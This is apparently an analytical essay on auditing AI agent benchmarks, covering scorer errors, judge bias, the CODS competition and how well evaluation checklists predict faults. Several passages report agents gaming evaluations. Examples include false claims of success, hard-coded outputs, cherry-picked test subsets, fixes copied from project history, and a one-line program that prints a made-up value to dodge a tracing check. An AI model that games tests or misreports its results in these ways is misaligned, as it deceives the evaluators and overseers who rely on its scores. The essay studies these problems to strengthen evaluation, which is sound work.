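| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The scorer rejected acceptable work in 16 runs (10.7%), and another 7 (4.7%) involved a broken task. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scorer failed it. On AssistantBench, whose questions are about the live web, an agent got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

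The samples are too small to compare the benchmarks closely. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but its true rate of wrong verdicts could still be as high as 14%. WebArena had 5 in 23 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

When Dong and colleagues removed screenshots from the logs, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 scorer errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An auditor with text-only logs would have considerably overestimated how accurate the scorers were.

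The result also depends on who reads the logs. On the 104 runs that both groups of people and both models labelled, the groups found wrong verdicts in 20.2% and 13.5%, GPT-5.5 in 13.5%, and Claude in 7.7%. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. These runs include every disagreement between the models, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher. The reported 95% interval for the overall rate of wrong verdicts, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts for chance in which runs were chosen but not for differences between readers.

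Diagnosing the agent's mistake was harder than judging the verdict. The two models disagreed on the verdict in only 11 of the 150 runs, while the other 63 disagreements were only about the diagnosis. Under the codebook, readers label the earliest mistake that caused the run to fail, rather than the most obvious one. Of the 122 genuine failures, 48 came from not checking results or not noticing feedback, 43 from bad planning, and only 17 from errors such as clicking in the wrong place. The most common problem, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". A simple program could flag many such runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, although Dong and colleagues haven't tested one.

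Kirgis and colleagues used logs to audit the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or scoring errors. Two judge models helped find possible faults but could not reliably confirm them. The researchers accepted 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Human reviewers also disagreed on some tasks, with a separate manual review by Amazon researchers reaching the same conclusion on only 41 of the 50.

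After Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, agents reliably solved 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 that remained, so they reliably solved only 0.4 of the 25 removed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues interpret the increase as capability that the benchmark had hidden, but removing half the tasks will roughly double any score if agents almost never solve that half, whether the tasks are broken or merely hard. The manual review is good evidence that the removed tasks are broken, but to learn how many of them the agents can solve, we would have to test them on repaired versions.

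### Runs that passed without earning it

An audit that looks only at failures can only raise a score. Let p be the measured success rate, e the share of passes that are wrong and f the share of failures that are wrong. The corrected rate is then:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent scores 60% and 10.7% of its recorded failures were actually successes, as in the computer-use audit. If every pass is genuine, the corrected rate is 64.3%. If 10% of the passes are also wrong, the corrected rate is 58.3%, which is below the original score. Dong and colleagues audited no passes, so their results can't show whether the five benchmarks underrate agents overall.

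Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, did examine passes. They put each one through four checks:

- Rerun the benchmark's scorer on the saved output and see whether it gives the same verdict.
- Trace the values in the answer to code that the agent ran or material that it read.
- Compare the agent's final claim with the rerun verdict.
- Run the task five times and see whether the results all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

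They tested five combinations of model and settings on each of two benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, which has long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Passes examined | 84 | 180 |
| Left after rerunning the scorer and repeating the task | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Some of the 77% of passes rejected on Agents' Last Exam may have been valid. An agent that passes three times out of five is unreliable, but it may have solved the task properly each time it passed. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed the repetition check, the most common reason for rejection. A pass was also rejected if the scorer could not run offline. This seems to have accounted for ten of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, because the share that survives rises to 25.7% without them.

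The tracing check comes closest to detecting unearned passes. It flags a run when a correct value appears in the answer but not in anything the agent computed or read, unless the task allows a direct answer. On Agents' Last Exam, it flagged 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed by hand all the flagged runs for two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and agreed with every flag. But a flag means only that there is no traceable computation. A strong model might work out a value without showing the calculation, which is a problem if the task requires a reproducible calculation but is hardly cheating otherwise.

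The check is also easy to evade. It caught 36 of 38 cases when the researchers inserted the right answer into clean runs without code that produced it, but only 2 of 45 when executed code wrote the same answer. An agent could therefore pass the check with a made-up value by having a one-line program print it.

False claims of success were common too. Among 97 tasks on Agents' Last Exam, the researchers confirmed between 17 and 55 such claims, depending on the model.

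Sediqin and colleagues also cite a finding that 27% to 78% of reported successes violated "procedural integrity". The finding comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which examined successes on τ-bench. The paper calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right result but conceals violations along the way. This definition is broader than the paraphrase because it also covers how the agent interacts with the customer, so the figure does not mean that up to 78% of successful runs skipped a required step.

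Faults in τ-bench also make the figure harder to interpret. Several of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues rejected require a cancellation that the written policy forbids, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the policy. If Cao and colleagues counted passes on these tasks, the benchmark itself caused some of the violations they found.

Whether a pass with a skipped step counts as false depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each task a list of yes-or-no questions about procedure and scoring the answers separately from the result. One of its tasks asks for the total points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. An agent based on GPT-4.1 got the right total but added the numbers without the required calculator tool, so it scored 84 out of 100 for procedure.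 An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for procedure but got the total wrong. GPT-4.1's result would be a success in a quiz, but the same shortcut would be a failure in a hospital that requires a record of every dose calculation. Separate scores let readers apply the standard that fits their own use. The study covers only 20 tasks and three models.

### 36,884 failure labels at CODS

The CODS organisers, Patel and colleagues, analysed 36,884 machine-generated failure labels, far more than any of these studies. The labels have 999 different titles. The most common, "Lack of Final Answer", appears 3,588 times (9.7%), and the ten most common together make up 34%. Grouping titles with similar meanings changes little, since the five largest groups make up 35%.

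The organisers also sorted the labels into broad categories, and there they describe "Answer Completion / Task Closure" as dominant, with more than 75%. They give no count for this category. Three of the five largest groups of titles are about other things:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Inadequate error handling | 3,605 |
| Contextual understanding | 2,101 |
| Redundant retrieval | 1,342 |

Together these are 19% of all labels. Task closure could exceed 75% only if about 93% of the remaining labels belonged to it. That is unlikely, because the remaining titles include "Insufficient Data Handling", with 605 labels. Redundancy is also ranked "moderate" and error handling "low" in the broad categories, although the error-handling group is nearly three times as large.

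The 75% could be a share of runs instead of labels. The judge scored 3,060 task runs across the two phases. If the labels come from the same runs, each run has about 12 of them. If the labels were also scattered at random, a category with 11% of them would appear at least once in about 75% of runs (1 − 0.89¹² ≈ 0.75). This would reconcile the two figures, but it is a guess, and the organisers present the number as a relative frequency. They could settle this by publishing the rule that assigns titles to categories and the count for each category.

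Even a correct count would not explain why the runs failed. A missing final answer is often a symptom of another problem. The agent may have reached a step limit, waited for a tool that had crashed, or searched for a record that did not exist. The organisers conclude that agents mainly need stronger rules for when to stop and give an answer, but if the problem is missing data, such a rule would turn missing answers into wrong ones. Two people could read 100 of these runs and label the earliest decisive mistake in each, as in the computer-use audit. They should include runs that the judge passed, because a "Lack of Final Answer" label on a completed task would mean that either the label or the verdict is wrong.

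### The hidden task with no marks at all

Hidden task 201 in CODS asks what types of time-series analysis the system supports. In all 35 runs, the judge gave zero on all six measures: task completion, data retrieval, verification, order of steps, clarity and hallucination. Zero is a good score only for hallucination. Patel and colleagues interpret this as the agents declining to act instead of making something up.

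A scorer fault would produce the same marks. If the judge crashed or returned something unreadable, and the harness filled every field with "false", the run would show no completed task, no clarity and no hallucination. The published figures give several reasons to suspect a fault of this kind:

- The matching development question was easy, with a success rate of 79%.
- The three hidden work-order tasks that nobody solved still earned marks for clarity in 31% to 43% of runs. A plain refusal should sometimes count as clear.
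- The runs came from many teams' agents. Even if each had a 90% chance of getting zero on everything, the chance that all 35 would is only 2.5%.
- The runs used about 20,000 tokens each on average. This is the lowest figure for any task, but the agents were not idle, unless the scaffold's standard instructions account for most of the tokens.

The hallucination marks are further evidence. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of −0.93 between hallucination and a composite quality score on the 22 tasks, but some of that correlation is built in because the composite subtracts the hallucination rate. The correlation between hallucination and task completion alone is −0.82, or −0.99 without task 201. On the other 21 tasks, the hallucination rate falls almost linearly as the completion rate rises. That trend implies a hallucination rate of about 80% for a task that nobody completes, but the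 rate for task 201 is 0%.

None of this proves that the scorer failed. The scaffold may have had no way to list types of analysis and every agent stopped at the same point, which would be a fault in the task. The log files may have been empty when the judge read them, which would be a fault in the evidence. Or the agents may really have declined. Reading a few of the 35 trajectories alongside the judge's raw output would probably show which explanation is right.

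A single hidden task is worth several times the winner's margin. If the verdicts on task 201 are wrong and only one of the top two teams solved it, rescoring could change the winner and therefore the prizes.

### Why the test of judge bias cannot clear the judge

Judge models have known biases. Dubois and colleagues warn that they can prefer longer outputs and sometimes favour outputs from models similar to themselves. Patel and colleagues tested for the first of these with 56 trajectories. They measured 32 features of each run and calculated how strongly each was correlated with success:

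| Feature | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Variety of tools used (entropy) | −0.43 |
| Tokens | −0.39 |
| Steps | −0.36 |
| Calls to the model | −0.36 |

Successful runs tended to be shorter and simpler. The organisers conclude that the judge does not reward length or complexity and is "robust".

The trouble is that "success" here means that the judge passed the run. The test shows that the judge passed short runs more often, but not whether those runs deserved it. Agents tend to take longer on hard tasks and when they are stuck, so even a perfect judge would pass fewer long runs. A judge that favours long runs could produce the same pattern, as in this invented example:

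| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Actually solved | 70 | 20 |
| Unsolved but passed by the judge | 0 of 30 | 20 of 80 |
| Passed by the judge in total | 70 | 40 |

This judge passes a quarter of the unsolved long runs and none of the unsolved short ones, a strong bias towards long runs. But short runs are actually solved more often, and this difference outweighs the bias. The correlation between length and success is therefore still about −0.30, and the organisers' test would not detect the bias.

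A judge is free of length bias if, among runs with the same true outcome, its probability of passing a run does not depend on the run's length. Testing this requires knowing whether the agent solved the task in each run. Patel and colleagues measured how the judge's verdicts vary with length but had no independent measure of whether the tasks were solved. More runs would not fill that gap. With 56 trajectories, the 95% interval for the correlation between verdict and number of steps is already about −0.57 to −0.11, so the negative relationship is probably real.

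To test whether the judge's errors depend on run length, the organisers could have people label each run as solved or unsolved without seeing the judge's verdicts. They could then compare how often the judge passed short and long runs that people labelled unsolved, and how often it failed short and long runs that people labelled solved. They should make these comparisons within each type of task, because work-order runs use by far the most tokens and almost never succeed. With 100 unsolved runs in each length group and a judge that passes about 10% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the example.

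The labels would also contain errors, as the disagreements in the computer-use audit show, so at least two people should read each run and the organisers should publish how often the readers agree. The labels could also test for other biases, such as a preference for confident answers. If CODS used AssetOpsBench's usual judge, Llama 4 Maverick, the labels could help show whether that judge is lenient towards the competition's agents, which all ran on an older Llama model.

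## Checking an independently built competition against a checklist

The CODS organisers had already found the fault in the t-match score when they compared their competition with the ten requirements of the Agent-Eval Checklist. Patel and colleagues report this result:

| Mark | Requirements | Details they give |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 6 | These include isolation of the agent from the evaluator, secrecy of the answers, rotation of test instances and prevention of tampering |
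| Partly met | 2 | Nobody tested the cleaning of the judge's input against deliberate attacks, and the documentation did not explicitly mention read-only files |
| Gap | 2 | Both concern the robustness of the evaluation, and the example is the t-match fault |

Their discussion gives no separate example of the second gap. That gap may be the lack of a scorer audit before release, since they say such an audit would have caught the t-match fault.

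If the ten requirements are a minimum standard, CODS did not meet it. Patel and colleagues interpret the comparison more favourably, saying that the checklist "independently validates most of our infrastructure by design" and offering the comparison as evidence that the checklist itself is useful.

### The organisers' argument

Builders who know a checklist in advance can add whatever satisfies it without improving the benchmark. The CODS organisers could not have done this, because their competition ended in November 2025 and the checklist came out in 2026. They had also found the t-match fault through their own analysis. If checking against a list that other people wrote turns up the same fault, the list probably covers something important.

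The dates rule out the possibility that the competition was built to the checklist. But both could have drawn on the same ideas, since hidden test sets and sealed containers were common practice long before either existed. CODS also needed these measures for confidentiality. Its sponsors' compliance rules excluded running the competition on Kaggle or Hugging Face. Patel and colleagues explain that they chose Codabench's containers, the locked sections of code and the hidden phase because they needed to run agents on confidential industrial data.

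A competition that protects confidential data will tend to do well on isolation and secrecy, but confidentiality gives the organisers no reason to check whether the parts of a score are on the same scale. A competition that took data protection seriously would therefore probably get a pattern of marks like that of CODS, whether or not the checklist is good at finding faults.

The gap on scoring is even weaker evidence. The organisers rated their own competition after the results were out, when they already knew about the fault. They would almost certainly have marked a gap against a requirement on scorer robustness, even if that requirement would never have helped anyone discover the fault.

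Whether it would have helped depends on how a rater applied it. A rater who tested the formula with extreme values would have seen the fault at once, but one who only read the formula could easily have missed it, because the weights add up to 1, as they should.

Using the same comparison to validate both the competition and the checklist is also somewhat circular. The organisers have to assume that the checklist is a good measure before they can use it to validate the competition, and checking that assumption against the competition requires a separate and reasonably complete account of the competition's faults.

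I put more weight on the two "partly met" marks, because they point to weaknesses that the organisers' other analyses missed. Cleaning the judge's input was especially important at CODS. In the execution track, teams could rewrite the code that selected and tidied the agent's answer before the judge read it, and the better teams did. WaterLevel ranked candidate outputs by keywords and removed unwanted text, while horizon scored its responses and could have a language model clean them up. These techniques are legitimate, but the same code could have added a sentence telling the judge to report success.

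Nothing in the retrospective suggests that any team did this. The organisers have source code from 331 submissions, so they could search it for text addressed to the judge. They could also insert such text into a few failed runs and see whether the verdicts change.

The organisers could have settled the mark for read-only files even more easily, since they had the container and could have tried to write to its protected files. Instead, they gave partial credit because the documentation didn't cover the matter, so the mark doesn't show whether an agent could have changed anything.

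### Faults that the comparison did not connect to the checklist

The retrospective contains evidence of several other problems:

| Problem | How it is known | Connection the organisers make to the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| t-match on the wrong scale | The organisers report it | Marked as a gap |
| Coarse scores, with 8 distinct public values among 20 planning entries and 5 among 13 execution entries | The organisers report it | None |
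| Weak agreement between public and hidden execution scores | The organisers report it | None |
| Unclear account identity, with 78 of 149 teams listing several accounts | The organisers report it | None |
| Incomplete code archive for the winner's execution entry | The organisers report it | None |
| Hidden tasks very similar to the development tasks | Visible in the task list, and deliberate | None, and they mark rotation as met |
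| A public score of 71.43, which no number of passes out of 11 can produce | Visible in the score tables | None |
| A hidden task on which every run got zero on all six measures | Visible in the results, and the organisers attribute it to the agents | None |

The organisers connect one of these eight problems to the checklist, or perhaps two if the unexplained gap counts. Even a perfect result on the checklist would therefore have left most of the problems in place. The problems are not equally serious, and some may have innocent explanations. For example, the weak agreement between public and hidden scores could be largely chance. The checklist is also mostly about security, so it would be unfair to expect it to cover team accounts.

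The leaderboard's scores were too coarse to separate submissions that involved very different amounts of work. One planning submission reached the highest public score, 72.73, with code that was 98% similar to the starter template and had only cosmetic edits. Another submission with the same score had a prompt about 12 times as long and more than twice as much code.

More isolation or secrecy would not have fixed this, because submitting a lightly edited template isn't cheating. The organisers would probably have found the problem by running the untouched template several times before the competition opened. If its score was already close to the highest anyone could realistically reach, they needed different tasks.

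The organisers' recommendations also go beyond the checklist. They advise future competitions to test different abilities in separate tracks, report scores for individual skills, put all score components on a common scale, and publish team records, container fingerprints and versioned code. Only the common scale addresses the gap they describe, and the other recommendations came from studying their results.

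### How scoring can be auditable and still be wrong

In an appendix, Patel and colleagues list scoring auditability among the checklist requirements that their infrastructure satisfied. This mark and the gap on scoring can both be correct, since outsiders can recompute a score even if its formula is faulty. Recomputing it can also help them find the fault.

The same happened at CODS. Anyone with the ranking workbook can find the t-match fault. If the organisers had kept the workbook private, the fault would still have been there, but no outsider could have found it.

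Even so, "partly met" would be a fairer mark for auditability, because the t-match measure is undefined and the 71.43 is unexplained. Patel and colleagues warn that rankings like theirs can depend on implementation choices participants cannot see. An audit after the prizes are awarded helps future organisers but comes too late for a team that should have won.

### Compliance, agreement and prediction

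The organisers' comparison runs together three questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed | Evidence from CODS |
|---|---|---|
| Does the competition comply? | A mark on each requirement, with proof | Ten marks from the organisers, some with reasons |
| Do raters agree? | Marks from at least two people working separately | One set of marks |
| Does compliance predict fewer faults? | Marks for many competitions, and faults that other people found separately | One competition, whose faults the raters already knew |

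A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Two raters could agree perfectly on whether a document mentions read-only files, even if the mention has no bearing on whether agents tampered with anything. A requirement could also predict faults well when an expert applies it but be too vague for anyone else to get the same result.

Some of the CODS marks look open to disagreement. The organisers withheld the wording of every task during the competition, which supports their mark for secrecy, but they took the development tasks from a public pool of 141, so a stricter rater might give only partial credit. They also replaced 11 tasks with 11 others, which is enough for rotation if the tasks simply have to change, but a rater who wanted the new tasks to be substantially different would probably not be satisfied.

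The CVE-Bench revision provides a little evidence that ABC can find real faults, though the people applying it were insiders. The evidence that benchmarks with higher ABC scores have fewer faults is weaker still. OSWorld scores 64.3 on ABC and WebArena scores 45.4. When Dong and colleagues audited failed runs, they found a scorer error or a broken task in 10 of 57 on OSWorld (18%) and 5 of 23 on WebArena (22%). The benchmark with the higher score did have the lower fault rate, but the difference could easily be chance, and two benchmarks can't establish a trend.

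### Outside assessment and self-assessment

Zhu and colleagues used ABC to assess ten benchmarks, mostly other people's work, so they had less reason to be lenient. They also ran experiments, which confirmed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks.

The ABC paper's assessment was not fully independent of the benchmarks it covered. Andy Zhang, a co-author of the paper, was also first author of the paper that introduced Cybench, the only one of the ten benchmarks to earn every applicable task and outcome point. Cybench may well deserve its marks, since people verified its tasks and it has a working reference solver, but an assessment by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

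Outsiders also know less about a benchmark than its builders do. Zhu and colleagues often gave as their reason for a mark that a paper "does not discuss" or "does not mention" something, so such marks partly measure how thoroughly the builders described their work. A builder can lose a point by not writing down a precaution they took, and might keep one by describing a precaution that doesn't work.

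Even one team can apply the same item inconsistently. SWE-Lancer and KernelBench both lost the point for isolating answers (T.5). SWE-Lancer also lost the point for exploitable faults (T.10) because of the same weakness, but KernelBench kept that point, and the assessors commented that they had found no vulnerabilities.

OSWorld's marks have a similar problem. It lost the point for a stable environment (T.6) because its scorer checks live web pages, but it kept both points for service availability (T.2 and T.3) because the assessors recorded that it used no online services. If live web pages count as online services and OSWorld loses both points, its task score drops from 80 to 60 and its overall score from 64.3 to 57.6, moving it from fifth place to seventh.

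*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Agent4Sci, which is a useful comparison with CODS on self-assessment. Agent4Sci has 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks, and in each task an agent tries to improve on a published machine-learning model. The paper includes an appendix on ABC and its publisher's standard checklist, which the builders filled in themselves. They answered "No" when asked whether they reported statistical significance properly, because their main experiments used only one run for each agent and task.

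A candid answer like this makes the builders' other answers somewhat more credible, but it doesn't show that their safeguards work, and the CODS organisers were also candid about their gaps. The stronger point in Agent4Sci's favour is that its builders tested some of their safeguards.

The builders began with a pilot on 12 tasks, using the original code and data as released. On 5 of them, agents gamed the evaluation by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose a model, changing the metric, or hard-coding the final outputs. In response, the builders withheld the test data from the agents, had a separate agent run each submission on it, and had another agent check the trajectory for misconduct. Two reviewers also checked every rebuilt task independently and settled disagreements by inspecting the code and rerunning it.

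Zhong and colleagues then tested the auditing agents on pilot runs known to contain cheating. Auditors from three model families caught every case. CODS had no comparable test for the cleaning of its judge's input.

The auditors found no misconduct in the main experiments, which ran four agents once on each of 25 tasks. Even if the auditors never miss anything, zero cases in about 100 runs is compatible with a true misconduct rate of up to about 3%. Their detection rate is less certain. If the pilot supplied only five known cases, one for each task with cheating, catching all five would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 55%. These cases also came from the pilot that shaped the safeguards, so they can't show how well the auditors would recognise a new kind of cheating. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors could have missed subtler misbehaviour.

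Builders and outsiders have complementary strengths, so a sensible arrangement would use both. The builders would provide evidence for every mark, such as the output of an attempt to overwrite the tests. An outsider would then choose some marks and try to prove them wrong. This would take the outsider less time than a full assessment, and the builders would have a reason to be careful with every mark because they wouldn't know which ones the outsider would choose.

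### What a tick was worth on SWE-bench Verified

Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified the points for isolating answers and for having no exploitable faults. Their recorded reasons were that the agent could not access the host file system or the correct answers, and that they had found no vulnerabilities.

Later studies of agents' logs reported that agents in software-repair tests of this kind sometimes took a fix from the project's history. Kirgis and colleagues also list agents that returned hard-coded solutions and others that reproduced a figure by reading a text file instead of running the code.

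The history shortcut works because a software project's folder usually includes a record of its changes. If a benchmark's builder copies the folder without removing later changes, the record can contain the project developers' own fix for the bug that the agent is supposed to fix. The agent can then find the answer in its working folder, without access to the host file system. So even if the assessors were right about the host file system, they had not shown that the answers were out of reach.

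A tick for "no vulnerabilities found" is worth only as much as the search behind it. Suppose that half of all benchmarks have an exploitable fault, and that assessors find 60% of these faults and never raise a false alarm. Among benchmarks that get the tick, the share with a fault is then:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

The tick lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Readers could judge it better, and spot untested routes, if assessors listed the routes they had tried, such as the host files, the tests, the project history and the internet.

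A tick can also become outdated even if the benchmark hasn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues expect more capable agents to find more creative shortcuts, so a search for shortcuts using one generation of agents is weaker evidence about the next. Each mark should therefore include a date and the name of any agent used in the test.

### A stronger test of a checklist

A study that could show whether a checklist predicts faults would go roughly as follows:

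1. Researchers choose several competitions before anyone has looked for faults in them. Choosing ones already known to be faulty would make the checklist look better than it is.
2. They freeze the material available before the results came out, including the code, the containers, the documentation and the scoring formula with the range of each component. They remove any ranking or retrospective.
3. Two raters mark every requirement separately, with a piece of evidence for each mark. They don't know the results, and the rules for partial credit are fixed in advance.
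4. A different team looks for faults without seeing the marks. It runs null agents and reference solvers, recomputes the ranking, and reads a sample of passes and failures.
5. The researchers match the marks to the faults, using rules they wrote before the study began.

The fault audit has to include logs, because some serious errors appear only there. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, overly strict margins for correct answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

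CODS would be a poor test case now, because its main scoring fault is public and raters may have heard of it, but it would be good material for training raters.

Here is an invented example with six competitions and ten requirements, for 60 marks from each rater. Partial credit counts as a gap.

| | Rater B: met | Rater B: gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: met** | 38 | 5 |
| **Rater A: gap** | 7 | 10 |

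The raters agree on 48 of the 60 marks, or 80%. Because most marks are "met", they would agree on about 61% by chance. Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.49, which is only moderate agreement. The researchers should report this figure before the raters discuss their differences, since it shows how much a mark depends on who gives it.

The raters then discuss the 12 disagreements, still without knowing the results, and settle on 16 gaps. The audit team finds 25 faults. Twenty of these fall under one of the requirements, each under a different mark, and the other five are outside the checklist:

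| | Fault found | No fault found |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked as a gap (16)** | 12 | 4 |
| **Marked as met (44)** | 8 | 36 |

Precision is the share of marked gaps that correspond to a real fault, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Gaps marked at random would be right about 33% of the time, because 20 of the 60 marks have a fault behind them. Recall is the share of faults that the raters caught, here 12 of 20 (60%) for faults within the checklist's scope and 12 of 25 (48%) for all faults. A study should report both recall figures, because in-scope recall measures how well the requirements work, and the drop to overall recall shows how much they leave out.

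In the second table, 8 of the 44 requirements marked as met (18%) have a fault anyway, compared with 33% of all requirements. So in this example, compliance predicts fewer faults.

Six competitions would be too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for a recall of 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%, and it would be wider still if faults tend to cluster in badly run competitions. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 92 faults within the checklist's scope, or 28 competitions at the same rate. That many may not exist yet, since Patel and colleagues count only three that test agents, including their own, in their survey of recent competitions. Researchers would probably have to add ordinary agent benchmarks with public leaderboards.

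The audit team will also miss some faults. If the raters caught a fault that the auditors overlooked, the study would count it as a false alarm, and precision would look too low. If both groups missed a fault, it wouldn't appear in the tables, and recall would look too high. Researchers could partly correct for this by planting known faults in copies of a competition, such as a component on the wrong scale or a test file that the agent can overwrite. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the study should report results for the two kinds separately.

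The study should also include a pair of raters who get the same material and time but no checklist. If they find as many faults, the benefit comes from having someone look carefully before the results are out, and organisers could get it without the checklist.
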